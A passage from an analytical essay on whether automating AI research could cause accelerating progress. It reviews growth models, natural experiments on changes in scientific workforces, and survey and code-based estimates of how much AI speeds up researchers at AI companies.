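Whitfill and Wu start from full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead models automation as gradual and examines when progress would keep accelerating if compute and human staff stayed fixed. It separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

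Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the Baumol effect eventually stalls progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. This helps somewhat, but total effort is still limited to what its people and existing AI workforce can supply together, and a fixed amount of effort can't keep up as ideas become harder to find.

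For each condition, the paper calculates a return, the number of doublings gained from each doubling of cumulative research input. Both have to be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The second return describes the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. It can exceed 1 even though the tasks are complements, because automation keeps shrinking the human share. This model therefore allows an explosion with σ below 1. Whitfill and Wu's does not, because the complement in their model is compute for experiments, which automation cannot replace.

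The paper's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Capability seems to be improving much faster than an explosion requires, and efficiency only just fast enough. In 200,000 simulations that varied the six inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time, and the efficiency return was lower than the capability return 80 per cent of the time. The 49 per cent reflects ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

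Whether an explosion occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The result also depends on how research input is measured. The paper takes efficiency to grow 2.5-fold a year and research input, measured only by staff growth, to grow 2.4-fold. If research input has instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return falls to 0.84 and the condition fails. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion harder to achieve than either return suggests.

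### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop at AI companies is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, and they multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

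They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. From the historical relationship between training compute and scores, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration can continue only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

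The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, although that figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and the acceleration would fade without more people or chips.

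Both numbers could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and it applies only to human labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 60 per cent, or only 3 per cent per point.

But the threshold may also be too high. It relies on an estimate that efficiency triples each year, while Anson Ho later estimated tenfold growth across all parts of model development. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level over the next eight, the later gain was about 12 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and don't rule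 out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

For the symmetry argument, the 9 per cent estimate is mainly useful for describing companies where people still do much of the research. It cannot show how strong the feedback loop would be at AutomatedCorp, where each improvement in AI would improve every researcher.

### Loops that run through chips and revenue

The thought experiment holds compute fixed, but over several years faster research could also lead to better chips and more money to buy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome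 the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Such loops can sustain an acceleration together even when none could do so alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the pace of software improvement by 0.8 per cent and that of chip improvement by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the pace of chip improvement by 0.6 per cent and that of software improvement by 0.4 per cent. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration by itself, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. The two together can if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers, which measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, is above 1. Here it is 1.06, so progress in both sectors accelerates.

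In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The model's output becomes infinite, a result called a singularity, within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads fast enough. The most important assumption is that software research is fully automated from the start, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it.

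The economic loop can also make a slowdown worse, unlike the loop through AI researchers. A company whose models improve slowly may lose customers and investors, and then buy fewer chips. This loop does not need automated research, and Cunningham and colleagues think its effects on individual AI companies are already evident. Over several years, it would therefore increase both the slowdown and the speedup. It would have little effect on either within a year, because chips and data centres take time to build.

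### The time it takes to go round

All of these equations assume that an improvement starts helping with research immediately. Ord calls the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If each new generation of AI takes three months to design, train and put to work, there are only four generations a year, so capabilities remain finite after any number of years, even if each generation improves them by a larger factor than the one before.

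Ord describes a range of growth paths that eventually outpace any exponential but never become infinite. In one of them, the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Jones's equation leaves out such paths because it relates the pace of progress to a fixed power of A. For the first year or two after automation, the difference between the two kinds of growth may matter less than the generation time.

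Some improvements have a short generation time. Software that runs existing models with less compute might provide extra researchers within days, but a better training method helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. Forethought tried a version of its simulation in which companies retrain each model from scratch and use part of their software progress to shorten the training runs. Its main conclusions held, but they are about how much progress fits into a year, and fitting more progress into a year does not require the generation time to fall to zero. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work could weaken the loop further if the ceiling rose more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

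## Evidence from fields that lost researchers, gained them or sped up one step

No experiment has made a laboratory's staff 50 times slower, but governments, wars and early deaths have suddenly changed the number of researchers in some fields, for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going. These natural experiments, as economists call them, are more informative than ordinary hiring. Promising fields attract people, so it is usually hard to tell whether researchers cause progress or follow it.

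Natural experiments can still be misleading. When a university's best physicist moves abroad, the university's output falls, but the field's output may not. When a famous scientist joins a field and attracts others to it, the field gains more than one researcher.

### Losing scientists

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the retirement of civil servants who were not "of Aryan descent", including university staff. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, count 93 dismissals in chemistry by 1941, about 17 per cent of the university chemists in Germany and Austria.

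Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to measure how losing scientists affected a department's output, and compared this with the effect of losing buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

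A standard deviation measures how much output varies, so these figures don't translate directly into slowdown factors. But their ratio implies that a given percentage of the scientists mattered about four times as much as the same percentage of the buildings. If the elasticities of output with respect to scientists and buildings add up to 1, they are about 0.8 and 0.2.

The bombing also provides indirect evidence about the effect of gaining researchers, because losing buildings leaves a department with more scientists per remaining laboratory. With those elasticities, losing a tenth of the buildings reduces output by about 2 per cent. Under constant returns to scale, 11 per cent more scientists in undamaged buildings would therefore have raised output by about 9 per cent, so these departments were short of scientists rather than space.

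AI companies may be in a different position. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that ordinary laboratories and basic equipment are easy to replace, which fits the universities' recovery. Chips are standard products too, but a company can't quickly replace them when every supplier has sold out. Much of today's research also depends more on expensive equipment than research did in the 1930s.

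The loss lasted partly because departments replaced the dismissed scientists with weaker ones. According to Moser and colleagues, who summarise Waldinger's earlier studies, doctoral students also did worse after their department lost professors, but the decline in departments' output did not come from colleagues becoming less productive. So most of the initial loss was the work that the dismissed scientists would have done there, and many of them did it elsewhere. Of the 93 chemists, 26 became professionally active in the United States and 26 in Britain, so the department-level figures overstate the loss to science as a whole.

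In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. MIT News reported that collaborations already under way did not suffer, and that the decline appeared only several years after the death. UC San Diego, describing a version of the study with 8,220 coauthors, reported that output fell most among those whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Losing the star's ideas seems to have affected coauthors more than losing the star's labour.

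These figures exclude the papers the stars would have written and any effect on people outside the stars' circles, who may have benefited. In a follow-up study, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked at whole research areas after a star's death. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) gives the results of an early draft. Collaborators published far fewer papers in the area, but output from everyone else rose by 8 per cent on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and often came from scientists new to the area.

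When a leading researcher dies, the field can suffer less than the decline in their collaborators' output suggests, because others take over. Everyone at SlowCorp is slow, so there are no full-speed researchers to make up the loss. The modest effect of one death is therefore weak evidence about the effect of slowing down an entire workforce.

The war in Ukraine has removed people and equipment at the same time. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists were producing about 10 per cent fewer papers. They also found that about 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation and that 22 per cent of top universities had suffered physical destruction. These figures don't separate the effect of losing people from the effect of losing equipment.

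### Gaining scientists

Moser and colleagues followed the 26 chemists who reached the United States, using the US patent office's technology classes to represent research fields. German and Austrian academic chemists had patents in 166 classes, and the émigrés had patents in 60 of those. After 1933, American inventors' patenting rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' 60 classes than in the other 106. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to the NBER, which published a version of the study.

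The émigrés might have chosen, or been pushed into, fields with unusual prospects in America. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when nobody was choosing a field with emigration in mind. This raised the estimate from 31 to 71 per cent. The 31 per cent estimate fell most when they allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, so part of it may reflect growth that had already begun.

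The 26 émigré chemists could not have produced such an increase by themselves, since they took out about ten patents a year at their peak. American inventors took out about 1.37 million patents in the 166 classes between 1920 and 1970, an average of roughly 160 per class per year, or almost 10,000 a year in 60 classes of average size. Nearly all of the increase came from Americans who had recently entered the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Inventors who were already in those fields did not become more productive.

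The result doesn't estimate labour's elasticity, because the arrival of a few experts changed what many other people worked on, and those people brought their own time and their employers' money. AutomatedCorp's researchers could also move to a promising new method if they opened one up, but they would still have to share a fixed supply of chips, so the company couldn't grow in the way American chemistry could.

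American mathematics had less room to grow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) tracked the 29,392 mathematicians already working in the United States. The émigrés increased the number of mathematicians there by only about 1 per cent, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans. In the fields where Soviet mathematics had been strongest, they came to write about 12 per cent of the papers.

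The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in mathematics departments that granted doctorates barely changed, from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later, and it fell at the leading departments. American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped completely with Soviet mathematics each published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than those whose work was unrelated, a loss equal to about a third of the average American's output. Some Americans moved to less productive institutions or stopped publishing.

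To find the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the Americans would have written without the influx. For the shorter period, they extended the Americans' career patterns from before 1992. For the longer one, they used the difference between mathematicians more and less exposed to Soviet competition.

| Papers per year | Expected without émigrés | Written by Americans | Written by émigrés | Actual total |
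|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | 7,831 |

Over the longer period, the total was 284 papers a year higher than expected, so about two-thirds of the émigrés' output was a net addition. The standard error is 167, however, so the result is compatible with no net addition and with the full 433. Over the shorter period, the total was 236 papers a year lower than expected, with a standard error of 190. This is also compatible with no change, but not with the émigrés' papers having added to the total without displacing any others.

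Paper counts are an imperfect measure of total research output. Borjas and Doran give every coauthor full credit, which counts joint papers more than once, and a paper count can miss a valuable exchange of ideas. For example, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor for help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, the longer-run estimate for citations looks similar to the one for papers, with an increase of about 4 per cent that could easily be chance.

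Fixed posts are an imperfect stand-in for fixed compute, though a sceptic about large speedups might treat them as one. A limit on posts mainly limits how many people can do research, whereas a limit on chips restricts what those people can try. A department that hired an émigré instead of an American may have improved, but its headcount stayed the same. The mathematicians' case shows that an influx of talent can produce little extra output when a field can't make room for it, but it is much weaker evidence about how useful that talent would have been with more room.

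### Doubling the money

A larger budget can buy both people and equipment. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government almost doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. Freeman and Van Reenen calculate in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that this was a real increase of 76 per cent by consumer prices, or 66 per cent by the prices that biomedical laboratories pay. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation in laboratory costs had reduced its real value by 10.9 per cent.

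Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles. A study they cite compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that the grant made only a small difference to how much they published.

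If output had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to NIH funding, a 66 per cent increase in funding would have raised output by about 29 per cent. That rise should have been visible in the number of papers, even if it took several years. But Freeman and Van Reenen caution that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, or whether the quality of papers improved. NIH was also not the only funder, so total biomedical funding may have risen by a smaller percentage.

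Laboratories used the money to hire many more postdoctoral researchers, often from abroad, but the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Part of a sudden funding increase can also go into higher pay if the supply of scientists is slow to respond. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that adjustment costs rise more than in proportion to the speed of change, so setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one. They think a gradual increase would have produced more science for the same money.

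The later budget squeeze damaged careers, though its effect on output is unknown. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate of grant applications fell from 35 to 24 per cent for experienced researchers and from about 21 to 15 per cent for first-time applicants. The number of principal investigators in NIH's own laboratories fell by 9 per cent. Scientists whom the boom had attracted were competing for fewer grants, so some of the harm came from the earlier rapid expansion rather than from the smaller budget.

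An automated company would avoid some of these problems because it could copy its AI researchers instead of waiting for new students or bidding up salaries. The doubling is therefore better evidence about the first years of a rapid expansion in human researchers than about the value of research labour once an organisation has absorbed it.

### Speeding up one step of drug discovery

The largest speedups come from drug discovery, where some steps became hundreds or even millions of times faster while the industry overall became less efficient. Jack Scannell and co-authors described this contrast in 2012 and named it Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the figures.

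| Step | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making drug-like molecules | perhaps 800 times as many per chemist per year | 1980s and 1990s |
| Sequencing DNA | more than a billion times faster | since the first genomes in the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's structure from X-ray images | at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work | about 50 years |
| Testing collections of compounds against a protein | a tenth of the cost | since the mid-1990s |

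Over roughly the same decades, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the total fall at about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Annual approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 until about 2010, while spending per drug rose steeply.

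The improvements brought so little benefit because drug development also depends on inputs that are scarce or steps that are slow. If making molecules accounted for a tenth of the cost of a new drug, making them 800 times as efficiently would have raised drugs per dollar by only 11 per cent. Drug development still takes 10 to 15 years, and only about a tenth of the candidates that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026). But the Baumol effect can't explain a hundredfold decline. Speeding up one step shouldn't reduce output if everything else stays the same, so other parts of the process must have become harder, more expensive or less effective.

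Scannell gives the most weight to the explanation that new drugs have to compete with better old ones. When a patent expires, the drug still works as well, but its price often falls to about 10 per cent of the original. Generic drugs made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. Companies have little reason to develop another drug for an illness that cheap ones already treat well, so research moves towards illnesses such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where earlier efforts have failed. Research on computer chips has also become less productive, but in drug research ideas may be as easy to find as ever, and only profitable ones have become rare.

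Stricter regulation and ethical standards are another explanation. Regulators require more evidence of safety and benefit than they did in 1950, which makes trials larger and slower. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s also tried treatments on patients in ways that would horrify people today, which Scannell thinks may have been extremely productive. On this account, testing in patients, the slowest step, became slower while the fast steps sped up.

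The third explanation is that companies have become worse at choosing what to test in people. The 2012 paper criticised a shift towards screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein that researchers believed caused a disease. If the protein doesn't matter, a faster search only finds more molecules that don't help patients. Scannell now emphasises predictive validity, meaning how closely the results of laboratory and animal tests match the results in patients. Tests that predicted well led to good drugs, which later became cheap generics and made further work on those illnesses unprofitable, leaving the illnesses for which the tests are poor.

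Suppose a company tests 100 candidates in the laboratory and takes the one with the best result into trials. If laboratory results and effects in patients are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen candidate's effect in patients will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate's. Testing 1,000 candidates raises this advantage to 1.62, and testing only ten lowers it to 0.77. The advantage therefore grows by a factor of 1.3 with ten times as many tests, but shrinks by a factor of 1.6 with a tenth as many. A fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.39 would cancel the gain from testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100.

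Slowdown and speedup effects can be asymmetric in a search even when no other input is scarce. An AI company that uses small training runs to choose among new methods faces the same problem. Faster researchers could suggest and test many more methods. They would gain less from this if the small runs predicted the results of large runs poorly, and more if they also used their time to design better tests.

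Events since 2010 fit the third explanation fairly well. Drug approvals have roughly doubled, and efficiency has risen modestly. Scannell attributes this partly to genetics, which has helped researchers match treatments with patients who share the same genetic fault, often in rare diseases where good tests are possible. The improvement looks smaller when measured in patients, because each new drug now tends to suit fewer people. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, which seldom have a single genetic cause.

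Scannell expected AI to help with chemistry but to have only a modest near-term effect on the whole industry, because good data were lacking for the steps that limit progress. That forecast predates the current generation of AI systems, but drug development had still not become proportionally faster or cheaper by the time of *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (2026). Failed candidates account for an estimated three-quarters of development costs, according to the 2026 review. If AI could identify all of them in advance, the cost of each approved drug would fall to about a quarter of what it is now. A speedup in chemistry alone could save as much only if chemistry made up most of the cost.

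The drug industry is also the only case here with a more than fiftyfold increase in total research effort. If approvals per dollar fell a hundredfold while annual approvals held steady, real spending must have risen roughly a hundredfold. This doesn't show that multiplying research effort by 100 achieves nothing, because the industry of 1950 could still look for new kinds of antibiotics and the first antidepressants, which today's industry can't discover again. For the same reason, a company that cut its spending to the 1950 level now would not get the 1950 results, so the industry's history doesn't show the effect of a slowdown either.

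### Comparing the two directions

Germany's loss and the United States' gain from the dismissed chemists cannot be compared directly, even though some of the same people were involved. Waldinger found a lasting loss of 0.2 standard deviations in the total output of university departments. Moser and colleagues found a 31 per cent gain in patents by American inventors in whole fields, and many of those inventors had entered the field after the émigrés arrived. The two results measure different kinds of output, from different groups of people, after changes in labour of different sizes.

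A fairer test would apply one method to both countries. Economists could measure German patenting in the classes where dismissed chemists had worked and compare it with German patenting in other chemical classes, as Moser and colleagues did for the United States. They would also have to separate the effect of the dismissals from the effects of rearmament and war.

The emigration of Soviet mathematicians may offer another comparison between losing and gaining researchers. The Soviet Union lost nearly 9 per cent of its active mathematicians, and those who left were more productive than those who stayed. Borjas and Doran's figures imply that those who stayed published 23 per cent fewer papers a year after 1992 than before, compared with a fall of 16 per cent among American mathematicians. The loss of colleagues could explain the small difference, but those who stayed were also working during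 their country's economic collapse.

The NIH budget's rise and later fall involved the same field and funder, but the rise was much larger, and Freeman and Van Reenen do not estimate how the fall affected output. Deaths of leading scientists have no counterpart in the other direction. Borjas and Doran quote Azoulay and colleagues as saying they could think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would show how much a field had gained while the scientist was alive.

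None of these pairs therefore allows a fair comparison of slowdowns and speedups. The changes are also far smaller than the 50-fold steps between the three imaginary companies. The table shows how many times each change would have to compound to reach a factor of 50.

| Change | Size | Repeats needed for a factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists dismissed in Germany and Austria | 17 per cent fewer | about 20 |
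| Soviet émigrés in the most affected fields of American mathematics | about 14 per cent more, counted in papers | about 30 |
| NIH budget, 1998–2003 | 66 per cent more in real terms | about 8 |
| NIH budget, 2004–2007 | 11 per cent less in real terms | about 34 |

Small changes in the number of researchers have nearly symmetric effects even when research inputs are strong complements, so even a perfect natural experiment with changes of these sizes would reveal little. With ρ at −1 and equal weights, a change as large as the NIH increase would give a slowdown factor only about 7 per cent larger than the speedup factor. For a change as large as the dismissals in chemistry, the difference would be less than 1 per cent. The standard error of Borjas and Doran's long-run total is about 2 per cent of expected output, so their method could not detect a difference that small.

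## Speedups measured in AI research

AI companies have already raised the effective labour of their researchers by giving them AI systems, and several have tried to measure by how much. They usually ask employees how much longer their work would take without AI. This method infers a speedup from a slowdown, and it usually overestimates the speedup.

### A week's work with and without AI

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of them on coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster without speeding up the rest. The same work now takes 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, or 22.5 hours in total, so the researcher finishes it about 1.8 times faster.

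But the researcher still works 40 hours. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, the researcher still does best by splitting those hours evenly between coding and other work. The researcher then produces eight times as much code as before and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, the same work would take 160 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, or 4.5 times as long.

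Asking how much slower the present work would be without AI would give a factor of 4.5, while timing the old tasks would give 1.8. The true gain lies between these figures. If code and other work have equal weights, producing eight times as much code and the same amount of other work raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

| Coding becomes | Speedup on the old work | True gain | Slowdown on the new work without AI |
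|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 times faster | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 50 times faster | 1.96 | 7.1 | 25.5 |

If the researcher divides the time sensibly, the true gain lies between the other two figures, whether or not the formula is Cobb-Douglas. The gain is at least 1.8 because the researcher could keep the old mix of tasks when using AI. It is at most 4.5 because the researcher could reproduce the new work without AI in 4.5 times the time. It would usually be less than 4.5, because a person without AI would write less code and find a quicker way to learn as much.

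Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an extreme example. In April 2026, the company's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

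Greenblatt proposes a better question in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*: if a company gave up its AI systems, how many times faster would all its staff have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to exactly make up for the loss? This multiple is the company's serial labour acceleration, which is 2.8 in the example. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be instead. Forecasters need the serial figure to compare a real company with SlowCorp or AutomatedCorp, because it puts AI assistance on the same scale as researcher speed.

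### METR's survey and trials

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. In the results, published in May, METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in the value of the work produced. Respondents estimated that AI sped up their tasks by a median factor of 3. On three questions about how much more value they produced, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times.

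In one of the value questions, METR asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, which is close to serial labour acceleration. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people lose time to coordination, but the answers were not clearly higher. Answers to a third question, about the share of their work's value they could have produced without AI, should have been roughly the reciprocal of answers to the first, but they noticeably weren't. People seem to find these hypothetical comparisons hard, so the difference between a gain of 1.4 and one of 2 may reflect the wording of the questions as much as the effect of AI.

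Several facts also suggest that the answers are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier research on this bias, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

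The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The rise is more believable than the levels because the same people answered in the same way for all three dates, although they had to recall the 2025 figure and guess the 2027 one.

METR's earlier trial shows that such impressions can be very wrong. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the tools of early 2025.

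METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, a speedup of about 1.2 times, and 4 per cent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR concluded that the data were unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one never finished a task without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

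The missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI helped most, so the estimates are more likely too low than too high. Even with better recruitment, the result would depend on which tasks people bring, because a trial of this kind measures time per task. METR thinks its developers brought a mixture of tasks they would have done without AI and tasks they do with it. In the example of the 40-hour week, such a trial could produce any speedup from 1.8 to 4.5.

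METR has also considered randomly taking away people's AI access for a month to learn how much they would pay to keep it. A company could use the same method to measure the effect on output, which would be a real slowdown experiment. The result would probably still exaggerate the gain from AI, because people who have reorganised their work around AI agents would do worse without them than people who never had them.

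### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are higher. It polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

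The poll asked about the kinds of projects that staff would have been working on anyway. If they answered strictly about their old tasks, a gain of 4 would be remarkable. Faster coding could at most double the speed of someone who used to code half the time, so their other work would also have to be about 2.7 times faster. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead thought of the tasks they do now, which would fit the code figures quite well. Producing eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, would take 4.5 times as long without AI. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic ran the poll, the increase in code was 5.8-fold, which gives 3.4. The reported 4 lies between these two results. Under Cobb-Douglas, the true gain would be 2.4 for the 5.8-fold increase and 2.8 for the eightfold increase.

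Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was much lower, about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had low confidence in this guess, and thought that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Accepting the figure of 4 would have reduced Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI automates coding from four years to 1.3.

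### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the code figures in July 2026 to estimate the gain without relying on anyone's impressions. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding and now produce M times as much code, then under Cobb-Douglas:

gain = M^β

With β at 0.5 and M at 8, the gain is 2.8. Surprisingly, the estimate hardly depends on whether coding and other research tasks are complements or substitutes. The table gives Kwa's results for several values of σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

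| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

If the tasks are strong complements, researchers spend less of their time on coding as it gets faster. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If the tasks are substitutes, researchers spend more time on coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is near e², or about 7.4, so the estimated gain barely depends on σ. An estimate that started from the speed of coding would depend on σ much more. If coding had become 8 times faster, the gain would be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2.

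Kwa's table also helps to estimate the strength of the Baumol effect in AI research. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy. In AI research, that value would require coding to be over 100 times faster and would leave Anthropic's researchers coding for less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Kwa considers this implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or above. This lower bound is weaker if some of the extra code is padding. In METR's 2025 trial, developers seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much real code. A σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 20 times faster, with 11 per cent of time still spent on it, which is easier to believe.

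Padding lowers the gain too. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, which reduces the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Both corrections together reduce it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code that is barely worth having, or write too much code because they enjoy writing it with AI. However, the calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

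This seems a better estimate than the poll's 4, because the company counted the code, and the amount of padding and low-value code can at least be checked. METR itself was more cautious in the same month, saying that code production is hard to convert into research productivity. Anthropic could improve on both estimates by publishing how its researchers divide their time. If they still spend about the same share of it on coding, σ is close to 1. A sharp fall in that share would mean that coding and the rest of their work are complements.

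### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, concluded that the company's overall progress was still "well short of" a doubling attributable to AI. Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain, and estimated that AI would double the overall pace only if that gain were roughly ten times larger, which would be about 40-fold.

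Anthropic's estimate implies that labour and compute are strong complements. In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, making staff 40 times faster would multiply research output by 1.95, close to the ceiling of 2, while making them 40 times slower would divide it by 20.5. If a third of overall progress comes from larger training runs and the rest from research, research output has to rise 2.5-fold for overall progress to double, and ρ would be about −0.7. In either case, the estimate implies that the slowdown would be far larger than the speedup.

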